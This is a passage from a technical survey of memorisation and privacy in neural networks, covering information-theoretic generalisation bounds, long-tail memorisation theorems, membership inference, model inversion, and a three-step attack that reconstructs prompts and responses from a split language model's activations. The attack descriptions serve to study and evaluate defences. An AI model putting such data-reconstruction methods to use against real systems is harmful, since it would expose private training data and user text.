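Here both losses are per-example averages of at most 1, and β must be greater than ½. With β = 1, 50,000 examples and a KL divergence of 500 nats, the test loss is at most twice the training loss plus 0.02, with 95% confidence. If the KL divergence is instead the 115,000 nats that 50,000 random labels require, the added term is 4.6, and the bound is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

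Real networks are usually in the second situation. Achille and colleagues point out that the code length of millions of weights is typically much larger than that of the labels, so one can't rule out that the network has memorised all the labels. Under the prior that Achille and Soatto use in their experiments, the bound is also uninformative because the KL divergence contains an arbitrary constant, which makes only differences between two values meaningful. However, they mention that Dziugaite and Roy obtained a meaningful bound for deep networks in 2017 using Gaussians for both distributions.

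### Random and real labels on CIFAR-10

If storing a random label adds as much information to the weights as it removes from the loss, networks should fit random labels when β is below 1 and ignore them when it is above 1. Achille and Soatto tested this prediction by training a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the weights by random noise, with the amount of noise learned during training, and used no weight decay or other regulariser.

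At low β the network fitted the random labels completely. As β approached 1 it abruptly stopped fitting them, at about the same β for training sets of different sizes. An all-convolutional network and a ResNet showed similar transitions on 10,000 images with random labels. With real labels, AlexNet still fitted the data without overfitting over a wide range of β above 1.

Achille and Soatto then fixed β at 0.1, took 30,000 images and replaced an increasing share of the real labels with random ones. The measured information in the weights rose with the share of random labels. For completely random labels, the increase was about 3 nats per image, close to the 2.3 nats that a ten-class label requires. Some excess is expected because the measure is an upper bound.

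In a separate test with real labels, test error was high at both extremes of β and lowest in between. As the number of weights in the network grew, test error levelled off instead of rising. The amount of information in the weights therefore tracked overfitting better than the number of weights did.

These experiments are good evidence that a strong enough KL penalty on the weights can prevent memorisation. But random labels are an easy case, because each one is short, appears once and doesn't help with anything else. Achille and Soatto did not test whether anyone could identify or reconstruct training images.

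They also argue that stochastic gradient descent has a similar effect without any added penalty. It tends to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so the weights need less precision. This tendency does not prevent memorisation by itself, because ordinary training still fits all the random labels.

### From the weights to the activations

Achille and Soatto also prove that low information in the weights leads to low information in the activations. Their result for a single linear layer concerns I(Z;X) plus a term for the overlap between units. If every weight has multiplicative noise with log-variance α, this total is roughly

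$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 - e^{-\alpha}\right)\ \text{nats per unit}$$

At α = 0.01, which means noise of about 10% on each weight, the formula gives 2.3 nats per unit. At α = 1, where the noise is larger than the weights, it gives 0.23. The derivation assumes the layer's inputs are uncorrelated and the activations are approximately Gaussian.

For a network with several layers, the theory gives only an upper bound on I(Z;X). Each layer's total is the amount above plus one nat, multiplied by its number of units, and the bound is the smallest of these totals. If the narrowest layer has 192 units, as the last hidden layer of their AlexNet does, the bound cannot fall below 192 nats, or 277 bits, which is far more than the 3.3 bits a ten-class label requires.

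Limiting the information in the weights limits the information in the activations, but the lookup table shows that the converse is false. The single-layer result also includes a lower bound, which doesn't hold for stacked layers because early layers can store a great deal while later ones pass on very little.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier example of an untrained network, which stores nothing about any dataset but can still preserve its input. In the theorem, "low information" means strong noise on the weights while the network processes its input. Fixed random weights have no such noise, so the theorem does not cover them.

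Trained networks normally have fixed weights too, a problem that Achille and colleagues took up in 2019. They asked how much noise could be added to the weights before the training loss got worse, and defined effective information as what the activations would still carry about the input under that noise. They estimated this amount of noise using Fisher information, which measures how quickly a network's predictions change as its weights change. Where Fisher information is low, more noise can be added and the effective information is also low.

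Effective information covers only the details that the trained classifier relies on. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that the last layer of an ordinary classifier often retains enough detail to reconstruct the image, so low effective information does not protect privacy from someone who can see the activations.

The experiments support the direction of the effect more than its size. Achille and Soatto scattered ten small squares over each MNIST digit and found that, as information in the weights fell, Z carried less information about the squares and just as much about the digit. They estimated the information in Z with a second network, and these estimates may be inaccurate. Achille and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found lower Fisher information with smaller batches and with fewer classes. In a toy problem where they could compute I(W;D) directly, it was about 4 nats,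 while the measure based on bell curves gave 4,000 to 5,000. A high value of that measure is therefore weak evidence of memorisation.

They also trained a network to tell zeros from ones, then repeated the training with one image replaced. The final weights changed very little compared with the precision the loss required, which suggests that the network had not memorised that image. However, they picked the image at random, and an unusual one might have changed the weights more.

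### What low information guarantees

A network that stores little about its training set cannot perform much better on it than on new data. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, turned this idea into a bound. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent training examples,

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{test}} - L_{\text{train}}\right]\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(W;D)}{2n}}$$

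with I(W;D) in nats. If the weights hold 1,000 bits (693 nats) about 50,000 examples, the average gap between training and test error is at most 8.3 percentage points. If they hold the 166,000 bits of the random labels, the bound is 107 points and tells us nothing. The true gap in that case is 90 points, because the network makes no errors on the training images and can only guess on new ones.

Later work tightens the bound by changing its information term. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) uses the mutual information between the weights and each example, while *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* uses random subsets of any size, including the whole dataset. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) replaces the weights with the prediction function, and so excludes information in the weights that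 never affects a prediction.

The converse of these bounds does not hold, so good performance on held-out data is no evidence that a model has memorised little. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its entire training set and compares each new input with it, yet it may predict new data very well.

### Average limits and worst-case limits

A cap on I(W;D) also does not determine which details the weights keep. Eighteen full card numbers, at 53 bits each, fit within a cap of 1,000 bits, and the gap between training and test error could still be small.

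Mutual information also averages over outcomes. If a training procedure outputs its whole dataset of 10 million bits once in 10,000 runs and otherwise reveals nothing, its mutual information with the dataset is only about 1,000 bits. Differential privacy (DP) with δ below 1 in 10,000 rules out this procedure.

From standard results about DP, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, derive a cap on mutual information for independent records. Leaving out small terms that depend on δ, an (ε, δ)-private algorithm can reveal at most

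$$2\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}-1}{e^{2\varepsilon}+1}\ \text{nats per record}$$

At ε = 1 the limit is about 2.2 bits per record, whether the record is a single number or a whole page. Across 50,000 records the total could reach 110,000 bits, over a hundred times the 1,000-bit cap, but the per-record limit prevents the algorithm from using those bits to store eighteen full card numbers. At ε = 8 the limit is 23 bits per record, nearly half a card number.

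### Why rare examples force a learner to memorise

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that a model that memorises less can lose accuracy on new data. Many real datasets contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of many rare ones. For example, a collection of bird photographs may contain only one picture of some species. If the model does not memorise the label of that picture, it has no other way to recognise the species later.

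The formal version divides the data into subpopulations and looks at those with exactly one training example, called singletons here. How much accuracy a learner loses by ignoring a singleton depends on how likely a new example is to come from the same subpopulation. Suppose there are 50,000 equally common subpopulations and 50,000 training examples. About 37% of the training examples are then singletons, and about 37% of new examples come from their subpopulations. In a ten-class problem where one example is enough to recognise its whole subpopulation, a learner that guesses on all of those new examples loses about 33 percentage points of accuracy.

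Memorising a singleton doesn't always help. Brown and colleagues describe an extreme mixture in which about n subpopulations share half of the probability and an enormous number of very rare ones share the rest. In a training set of n examples, about 80% are singletons, and roughly five in eight of those belong to subpopulations that will almost certainly never appear again. Memorising these has no benefit, but the learner can't distinguish them from the other singletons, and if it ignores all singletons, it does badly on about 15% of new examples. *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that mislabelled examples are just as hard to distinguish from useful rare ones.

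Feldman's theorem concerns label memorisation, so it explains why a model may need to remember a few bits about each rare example, but not why it would store the example itself, such as the exact text around a phone number.

### The next-symbol task

Brown and colleagues, who include Feldman, prove that some tasks do require this. They consider n training examples of d bits each and measure I(D;W|P), where P is the full distribution that the data come from. This is what the model W would reveal about the dataset D to someone who already knew everything about P. It counts only details specific to the sample, such as noise, and leaves out general patterns. Their theorem states that there are natural tasks for which every algorithm with nearly the best possible accuracy satisfies

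$$I(D;W|P) = \Omega(nd)$$

The notation Ω(nd) means at least a constant fraction of nd, the size of the whole dataset. The result applies to every learning algorithm and every kind of model.

One of the tasks is a simplified form of language modelling. Each subpopulation has its own reference string of d random bits. A training example contains the name of the subpopulation and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, and the label is the next bit. Noise flips each bit with a small probability. At test time, the model receives another noisy beginning of a string and must predict the next bit.

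The proof is easiest to follow as a game between two players. Alice holds the training examples and sends Bob a message, which represents the model. Bob holds a test example and has to predict its next bit.

1. When there are as many subpopulations as examples, about 37% of test examples come from a subpopulation that Alice has seen once. An algorithm with nearly optimal overall accuracy must therefore do well on singletons. Subpopulations are independent, so the proof can consider each one separately.
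2. About half the time, Alice's string is long enough to include the bit that Bob needs. His best prediction is then simply Alice's bit.
3. Alice does not know which position Bob will ask about. If Bob can answer correctly at almost every position, her message must contain almost all of her string. Adding up the remaining uncertainty over all positions shows that the message holds nearly (d + 1)/2 bits per singleton, which is the average length of a string with its label.
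4. Some of those bits describe the reference string, which belongs to P, so the proof subtracts them. What remains is the pattern of flipped bits. It has no value for prediction, but Alice cannot remove it because with only one example she can't tell which bits are wrong.

For equally common subpopulations, a flip probability of r and an error γ above the best possible, the resulting bound is approximately

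$$I(D;W|P) \ge \frac{n}{e}\cdot\frac{d+1}{2}\left[h(r) - h\!\left(\frac{2e\gamma}{(1-2r)^2}\right)\right] - n\log_2 n$$

where h(r) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability r. With 50,000 examples, strings of 10,000 bits and 5% noise, an optimal model must hold about 510 bits of pure noise per training example, or 26 million bits in total. If the model's error is 0.1 percentage points above the optimum, the figure falls to about 400 bits per example. At 0.75 points above the optimum the bound reaches zero, and no choice of r extends it beyond about 1.4 points. The theorem therefore applies to learners that are very close to optimal, and a regulariser that costs a few points of accuracy could escape it.

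The second task resembles image labelling. Each class fixes the values of a small set of features and leaves the others random, and the learner has to name the class of a new example. A learner with one example per class can't tell which features are fixed, so it has to retain most of them. With many examples of each class, it could identify the fixed features and produce a much smaller model, whose size grows with log d instead of d.

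Brown and colleagues relate this to information bottlenecks. If the dataset is the signal to compress and the true distribution P is the relevant variable, their theorem limits how far any learner can compress the dataset without losing accuracy.

### What the theorem assumes, and whether attackers can recover the data

The result depends on how much data the learner has. When subpopulations are equally frequent and have five examples each on average, only 0.7% of the training examples are singletons, and with enough additional data there are none. In long-tailed data the share of singletons falls more slowly, because a larger sample also includes new rare cases.

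The proofs also assume that subpopulations are independent. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language or images, but they believe weaker versions of the results would hold without it. In their view, the key condition is that examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner can't separate the two.

That last condition means that some sensitive content can be removed before training. If an engineer already knows that card numbers are irrelevant, the theorem does not imply that deleting them would reduce accuracy. The difficulty remains for details whose relevance nobody can judge beforehand.

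Even when mutual information is high, an attacker may be unable to recover the data, because decoding an example from the model could take an infeasible amount of computation. Brown and colleagues leave the general question open, but they attacked two simple classifiers trained on synthetic data from the image-like task, with 500 examples of 1,000 bits each. The attacker could query the model and knew the label of a singleton. In one attack, the attacker went through the bits in turn and kept whichever value made the model more confident in that label. In the other, the attacker tried each bit in many random inputs and took a majority vote.

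| Classifier | Error on new examples of singleton classes | Wrong bits, bit-by-bit attack | Wrong bits, voting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.7% | 0.0% | 33.1% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 6.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |

With the better attack for each model, the attacker recovered at least 97% of the bits on average, most of them irrelevant to the label. The neural network memorised examples from the singleton classes before it learned anything useful about those classes. After about 750 training steps, it still misclassified almost all new examples from them, but the attack already recovered nearly 90% of the bits. Early stopping would not have helped, because any model good enough to use had already stored the examples. These were small models trained on artificial data, so the results show that such attacks can work, but not how often they would succeed elsewhere.

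The theorem also conflicts with DP. The information an optimal model must hold grows in proportion to the length of the records, but the cap for a private algorithm barely depends on that length. In the example with strings of 10,000 bits, an optimal model must hold about 510 bits per example, but ε = 8 allows only 23, so no algorithm with that guarantee can be optimal on the task. The same is true of any other method that keeps I(W;D) low, including a strong KL penalty on the weights or heavy compression of the model. The loss of accuracy would fall on rare subpopulations, whose examples are often also the most sensitive.

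### Later results and replies

In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) prove a similar trade-off for a standard family of problems in which a learner minimises an average of convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions. They use a measure called conditional mutual information. Examples come in pairs, and a coin flip decides which one of each pair goes into the training set. Conditional mutual information is how much the trained model reveals about the flips.

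Every learner that comes within an error of ε of the optimum (here ε is not the privacy parameter) must reveal an amount of information about its training data of order 1/ε² in the general case and 1/ε when the functions are strongly curved. For ε = 0.01, these amounts are 10,000 and 100, up to constant factors. Attias and colleagues also construct an adversary that identifies a significant fraction of the training examples in particular problems. This goes further than the theorem of Brown and colleagues because it gives an explicit way to exploit the information. These problems are worst cases, and the bounds do not establish how much a typical network reveals.

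The main doubt about the long-tail results is whether real data resemble the constructions used in the proofs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) accepts the theorems but finds it unclear whether they generalise to more typical datasets, and warns that memorising many wrong labels can reduce accuracy. Brown and colleagues cite experiments by Feldman and Zhang in which label memorisation mattered on standard image datasets. Evidence for language came later, with *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), which describes itself as the first test of the long-tail theory on language tasks.

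*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine rare features it has memorised separately to handle combinations that never occurred in training. If so, memorising a rare example helps with inputs outside its own subpopulation, and a regulariser that removes this memorisation could harm generalisation more than Feldman's argument implies.

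## Experiments on classifiers and text encoders

An attacker with access to a trained network may try to work out which records it was trained on, or what they contained. An attacker who intercepts a representation Z may try to recover the photograph or sentence that the network is currently processing. The first attack relies on information stored in the weights and the second on information in Z, so a regulariser that prevents one may not prevent the other.

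### Random labels

The earliest tests on training data used random labels, which a network can fit only by storing them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, found that standard image networks fitted such labels almost perfectly, usually even with weight decay or data augmentation. However, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that dropout at a well-chosen rate lowered training accuracy on random data without harming performance on real data. Achille and Soatto's KL penalty on noisy weights prevented networks from fitting random labels at all.

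These tests show what a network can memorise, but not what it memorises in normal use. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) kept the real task and also gave every training image a random label. They trained a small extra layer, or head, to predict the random label from the representation at a chosen depth. Only the head learns from the random labels, so the rest of the network trains as usual.

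Researchers trained ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, on ImageNet photographs, each randomly assigned one of 100,000 labels. A random guess would be right once in 100,000 attempts, but after training, a head on the last layer gave the correct label for about 70% of the training images. The head failed when attached to a frozen network with untrained weights, so it cannot memorise the labels by itself. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, increasing dropout, weight decay or label smoothing lowered the head's accuracy.

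A high score means the representations of the training images are distinct enough for a single layer to tell them apart. Representations of new images might be just as distinct. The score therefore reflects both what the weights have stored about the training images and how finely the network separates images in general.

Becker and colleagues also used the head as a regulariser. They added a penalty that grows as the head assigns more probability to the correct random label, and used it to train only the layers below the head. A strong penalty reduced the head's accuracy to chance. On ImageNet, test accuracy peaked at 68.5% with a penalty strength of λ = 10,000, a gain of 1.5 points. The gain disappeared when they reshuffled the random labels in every pass, so it came from the fixed labels.

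On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy, while training accuracy stayed close to 100%. On ImageNet, the penalty helped only when a large share of the data was kept. On a long-tailed version of the dataset, the network could no longer recognise the classes with few training images. Feldman's theory predicts this failure for a learner that ignores rare examples.

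The penalty also moved memorisation to earlier layers when it applied only to the twelfth and last layer. Heads on layers 10 to 12 became less accurate, while heads on layers 2 to 6 became more accurate. This matches the earlier example of a lookup table in the early layers. Penalising all twelve layers prevented the shift but didn't improve test accuracy. Some memorisation may also persist in computations within a layer, which no head takes as input.

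### Membership inference against ordinary regularisers

The simplest membership attack needs nothing but the predicted label. The attacker assumes that a record was in the training set if the network classifies it correctly. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, show that on an equal mix of training and new records this attack is right with probability

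$$\frac{1+g}{2}$$

where g is the generalisation gap, the training accuracy minus the test accuracy. If a network is right on 100% of training images and 80% of new ones, the attack succeeds 60% of the time. More elaborate attacks rarely did much better in their experiments. Apart from MNIST, where every attack was weak, the best attack never had more than 1.5 times the baseline's advantage over guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that no defence can work unless it closes the gap, even if it hides the network's output probabilities. Their own regulariser penalises differences between the network's outputs on training data and on validation data.

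Ordinary regularisers also narrow the gap, so they should help. Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, tested eight of them against two attacks, using convolutional networks with four to nine layers trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The loss attack labels a record as a training example if the network's loss on it is below the average training loss. The learned attack trains a separate classifier to tell the network's outputs on training records from its outputs on new ones.

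They report an attack's advantage, which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for an attack that is always right. Without regularisation, the loss attack had an advantage of 9.6% on Fashion-MNIST, 35.8% on CIFAR-10 and 68.9% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, it was therefore right about 84% of the time. The CIFAR-100 network had a test accuracy of 57.3%, so its generalisation gap, which equals the baseline attack's advantage, was at most 42.7 points. The loss attack therefore had at least 1.6 times the advantage of the baseline attack, slightly more than the limit that Li and colleagues observed.

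For each regulariser, the table gives the setting that most reduced the success of the loss attack on CIFAR-10 while lowering accuracy by less than 5%. All changes are relative to the network without regularisation, which had a test accuracy of 81.9%.

| Regulariser | Setting | Change in test accuracy | Change in loss attack's advantage | Change in learned attack's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
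| Random cropping | c = 22 | −3.7% | −92.7% | −72.8% |
| Distillation | T = 25 | −2.4% | −78.2% | −100% |
| Spatial dropout | q = 0.25 | −0.6% | −59.5% | −36.2% |
| Label smoothing | α = 0.01 | +1.2% | −31.0% | +33.5% |
| Dropout | p = 0.5 | −3.4% | −28.2% | −16.8% |
| Early stopping | epoch 20 of 30 | −3.4% | −25.4% | −21.1% |
| Noise on the images | σ = 0.025 | −4.2% | −21.5% | −18.4% |
| Weight decay | λ = 0.0005 | +1.0% | −17.0% | +35.7% |

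Random cropping shifts each image at random, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. Distillation trains the network to match another network's output probabilities, which a temperature T makes less extreme. Spatial dropout removes whole feature maps instead of single activations. These three were also the most effective on CIFAR-100, but weight decay and dropout, which earlier authors had recommended as defences against membership inference, did poorly.

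Label smoothing is especially relevant here because it amounts to a KL penalty on the network's outputs. It takes a share α of each label's probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes. If u is the uniform distribution and p the network's output, the loss for an example with label y becomes

$$-(1-\alpha)\log p_y + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) + \alpha \log K$$

On CIFAR-100, label smoothing with α = 0.5, which gave the best test accuracy, raised the learned attack's advantage by 58.7%, from about 50% to 79%. Kaya and colleagues suspect that the network overfits to the smoothed labels and so gives more even probabilities on training images than on new ones. The loss attack checks only for unusually low loss, so it does not detect this difference. Distillation also trains the network to match a reference distribution, but it left the learned attack with almost no advantage. The effect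 of a KL penalty on outputs therefore depends on the reference distribution. An attack that ignores most of the output can also make a penalty look safer than it is.

People usually tune regularisation for accuracy rather than privacy. With the most accurate setting of each regulariser, the loss attack's advantage fell by an average of 40% on Fashion-MNIST, 22% on CIFAR-10 and only 14% on CIFAR-100. Allowing a 15% loss of accuracy raised the average reduction on CIFAR-100 to just 41%, so the hardest task remained the most exposed to the attack.

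### When the attacks fail

Kaya and colleagues also tested whether training images could still be told apart from new ones when both attacks failed. They changed each image in tiny steps until the network classified it confidently, then measured the size of the change. Without regularisation, training images needed a smaller change than new ones, 46% smaller on average for Fashion-MNIST and 86% smaller for CIFAR-100.

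With strong random cropping on Fashion-MNIST, both attacks did no better than guessing, but the average changes still differed by 5%. With noise added to the images, the loss attack had an advantage of 1.2% and the average changes differed by 12.3%. With distillation on CIFAR-10, the advantage was 5.4% and the difference was 22.2%. The researchers think some regularisers hide the differences that existing attacks use without removing the overfitting that causes them. Combining cropping with very early stopping almost eliminated the difference on CIFAR-100, but reduced accuracy by 46%.

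These differences are averages over groups of images, and Kaya and colleagues did not turn them into an attack, but they do support a comparison with differential privacy (DP). On Fashion-MNIST, DP with ε of about 3,000 cut the loss attack's advantage by 82% and accuracy by 4.1%, whereas cropping cut them by 91% and 3.0%. Judged by the attack alone, cropping was the better choice. But with DP at ε between 2 and 200, the attack was close to guessing while the difference between training and new images remained large. That difference shrank only when ε fell below 2, which lowered accuracy further.

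Closing the generalisation gap may not be enough either. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization*, found that networks with larger gaps were more exposed overall, but that the relationship reversed within groups of networks with similar architectures. Network size influences both the gap and the attack, so a simple comparison mixes the effect of size with that of the gap. In one example, widening the gap from almost zero to 91 points seemed to raise attack accuracy by 47 points, but the estimate fell to 30 after they adjusted for the number of parameters. They analysed six attacks and two defences, and concluded that defences based on regularisation weaken some causes of membership leakage but do not eliminate them.

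### The most exposed records

Average attack performance can hide severe leaks. Suppose an attacker can identify 500 of 50,000 training records with certainty and can only guess about the rest. The attacker's advantage on a balanced test is 0.5%, so the defence appears successful even though 500 people have lost their privacy.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) therefore argue for measuring how many training records an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only a tiny share of records outside the training set, such as one in a thousand. Their attack trains many networks, some with a given record and some without, then checks which group's confidence on that record is closer to the target network's. This accounts for how hard the record is to classify. Moderate confidence on an odd photograph can still reveal membership if networks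 trained without the photograph always get it wrong.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, applied this standard to five published defences, some of which use distillation. They used stronger attacks, measured leakage for the most vulnerable records, and found that the original evaluations had underestimated this leakage by about a factor of ten. None of the defences did as well as DP training tuned for accuracy, even though that training used too little noise to give a meaningful formal guarantee.

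Kaya and colleagues report averages of the kind that Aerni and colleagues criticise. These averages show that cropping and distillation protect a typical image against two simple attacks, but they don't show whether the methods protect unusual images, which the theory of long-tailed data suggests are the hardest to protect.

### Mutual information as a predictor of leakage

If mutual information predicted membership leakage, a bottleneck might be a more principled defence than cropping or dropout. *An Extension of Fano's Inequality for Characterizing Model Susceptibility* (Jha, Jha et al., 2020) proves a bound that seems to support this. Fano's inequality relates the information lost in a noisy channel to the probability of decoding a message wrongly. Here the message is the list of which candidates were in the training set D, and the attacker has to decode it from the network's outputs O.

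For m candidates, let V be the number of ways to make at most k mistakes. The probability that an attack makes more than k mistakes is at least

$$\frac{H(D) - I(D;O) - 1 - \log_2 V}{m - \log_2 V}$$

Suppose each of 1,000 candidates had an independent 50% chance of being in the training set, so H(D) is 1,000 bits. For k = 100, log₂ V is about 465 bits. If the outputs reveal 300 bits about the training set, any attack has at least a 44% chance of making more than 100 mistakes. If they reveal more than about 534 bits, the bound gives no guarantee.

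Jha and colleagues estimated mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points and compared the estimates with the success of membership attacks. Across four CIFAR-10 networks, the estimate fell from 2.01 to 1.17 nats while the success of one attack fell from 82% to 59%. The correlation between the two was 0.966. They report correlations of 0.996 on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and 0.955 on SVHN, a set of house numbers.

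These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With only four networks, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The networks may also differ in size or in how much they overfit, which could confound the correlations in the way Baluta and colleagues describe. The experiment also did not test whether adding a mutual-information penalty would make the attack fail. Jha and colleagues suggest this test for future work.

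The measurement also doesn't match the theorem. The theorem concerns I(D;O), the information that the outputs reveal about the whole training set, but the estimate of 2.01 nats, or 2.9 bits, looks like the information that a single output carries about its own input. If the outputs revealed only 2.9 bits about a training set drawn from 1,000 candidates, any attack would have about a 98% chance of making more than 250 mistakes. An attack with a success rate of 82% makes only about 180. The experiment may still have found a useful warning sign, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

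### Model inversion

Model inversion tries to reconstruct the contents of training records. For example, an attacker with a face-recognition network and a person's name searches for an image that the network assigns to that name. Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, defend against this by penalising the mutual information between the input and the prediction. For neural networks they use a variational information bottleneck (VIB), because the prediction depends on the input only through the representation Z and so cannot contain more information about the input than Z does.

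They tested the defence on several kinds of model:

- a linear regression that predicts doses of the drug warfarin, where the attacker tries to infer a patient's genotype
- decision trees trained on a survey of 553 people, where the attacker tries to infer the answer to a question about infidelity
- neural networks for face recognition on FaceScrub and CelebA, and for object recognition on CIFAR-10

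For each model, the penalty strength λ was varied and attacks were compared at equal accuracy. In every case, the penalty gave a better trade-off between accuracy and resistance to inversion than differential privacy (DP) did. In one comparison on CelebA, test accuracy was 80.8% for the network with the bottleneck and 81.4% for the one with DP. The images the attacker reconstructed from the DP network still shared many facial features with the target, while those from the bottleneck network looked like a different person. More accurate models were easier to invert, whatever the defence.

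Most of these attacks worked about as well for people's test images as for their training images. They therefore recovered what the network had learned about a group or an identity rather than details specific to the training images. To recognise a face, a network must encode something about it, even if it retains no individual photograph. One attack on CelebA, however, exposed training images more than test images. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger network had overfitted, or that the attack was better at detecting small differences because it had access to the weights.

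This also explains why DP did badly, since it does not hide patterns that many records share. Wang and colleagues show that to hide such a pattern in n records, the DP guarantee has to cover a change to all n at once. The bound on the likelihood ratio then grows from e^ε to e^{nε}, which is useless for 50,000 records and ε = 1. They conclude that DP cannot stop model inversion at any reasonable accuracy. This slightly overstates their result, because the bound is tight only in the sense that some private algorithm could leak this much, and others may leak less.

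The bottleneck's success is therefore evidence that limiting I(Z;X) makes predictions reveal less about inputs, but it is much weaker evidence that the network memorises less.

### Recovering an input from its representation

In some systems the attacker sees Z directly. For example, a phone may run the first layers of a network and send the activations to a server to avoid sharing the original photograph. Song and Shmatikov (2020), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, show that these activations can still leak private information. A network trained only to classify gender from photographs also learned to recognise race and identity, and its representations revealed both. They also tested censoring, which trains a representation to hide a chosen attribute, and found that it could not prevent the leak for some tasks.

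The theory of minimal representations partly explains this result. It guarantees the removal only of details that are independent of the target, and sensitive attributes often depend on the target. Suppose half the people in a dataset have a disease, and 80% of them smoke compared with 20% of the others. Any representation that reveals the diagnosis also reveals about 0.28 bits about smoking, and an attacker who knows the diagnosis can correctly guess whether someone smokes 80% of the time. Changing β cannot remove this leak without also hiding the diagnosis.

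A text encoder can discard details that don't help with its task, and noise can hide them with a formal guarantee. El Zein and Henderson (2026) combine the nonparametric variational information bottleneck (NVIB) with differential privacy (DP) for text embeddings, the vectors that represent a text. Here DP compares the noisy embeddings that two different texts produce, rather than the usual two training sets that differ by one record.

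A bottleneck's KL penalty does not provide such a guarantee by itself, because it is only an average over inputs. If two texts have bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same variance σ², the KL divergence between them is

$$\frac{\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With σ = 1, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats when the means are 1 apart and 200 nats when they are 20 apart. One remedy is clipping, which shortens any mean vector longer than a chosen length C to that length. No two means can then be more than 2C apart, so the KL divergence is at most 2C²/σ². If the noise also has a minimum variance, standard results turn these limits into an (ε, δ) differential privacy guarantee. For NVIB, the guarantee must also cover the position weights, because they can reveal how many parts of the text remain active.

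### A bottleneck in a split language model

The same problem arises when a company wants to fine-tune a large language model on a provider's server without revealing its text. The company can keep the first and last layers on its own machines and leave the middle of the model to the provider. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) shows that this gives little protection. The attacker in the paper is the provider, who follows the protocol but records all the activations that pass through the server and knows the weights of the company's layers from before fine-tuning.

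1. The attacker feeds the activations that leave the server into the original last layers, which gives a rough version of the response.
2. A small network, trained on only 50 example texts, makes a rough guess at the prompt from the activations that enter the server.
3. The attacker adjusts these guesses, 50 tokens at a time, until the original first layers produce activations that match the recorded ones.

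Gu and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on financial questions, medical questions and Dolly, a set of general instructions. They scored the attack with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the recovered text shares with the original and equals 1 for a perfect match. Without a defence, the average score for prompts and responses was between 0.80 and 0.985.

Gu and colleagues' defence puts a variational information bottleneck with an adjustable penalty strength between the company's first layers and the server. To protect the response, the defence also pushes the company's last layers away from their original behaviour and adds an adapter that gives those layers a private copy of the information the bottleneck removes. The comparison also includes an older defence that uses only a mutual-information penalty, which gives a better idea of what the bottleneck itself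 contributes. Gu and colleagues measure task performance by METEOR, which compares the model's answers with reference answers.

| Data and model | Attack score: none / penalty only / full defence | Task score: none / penalty only / full defence |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.868 / 0.167 / 0.017 | 0.560 / 0.510 / 0.516 |
| Finance, Llama 3 8B | 0.883 / 0.023 / 0.014 | 0.527 / 0.497 / 0.515 |
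| Finance, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.892 / 0.290 / 0.004 | 0.550 / 0.515 / 0.527 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.901 / 0.138 / 0.074 | 0.176 / 0.169 / 0.173 |
| Medicine, Llama 3 8B | 0.881 / 0.027 / 0.007 | 0.187 / 0.165 / 0.205 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.801 / 0.211 / 0.007 | 0.184 / 0.191 / 0.182 |
| Dolly, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.876 / 0.062 / 0.011 | 0.220 / 0.149 / 0.155 |
| Dolly, Llama 3 8B | 0.934 / 0.012 / 0.016 | 0.176 / 0.154 / 0.205 |
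| Dolly, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.985 / 0.139 / 0.270 | 0.183 / 0.171 / 0.163 |

The penalty alone provided most of the protection, and on Dolly it protected two of the three models better than the full defence did. The full defence lowered the task score by 2% to 8% on the financial questions and by 30% for Llama 3.2 3B on Dolly, but Llama 3 8B's task score rose on two of the three datasets. Adding DP noise directly to the activations was much less effective on the financial questions, where the attack still scored between 0.71 and 0.85.

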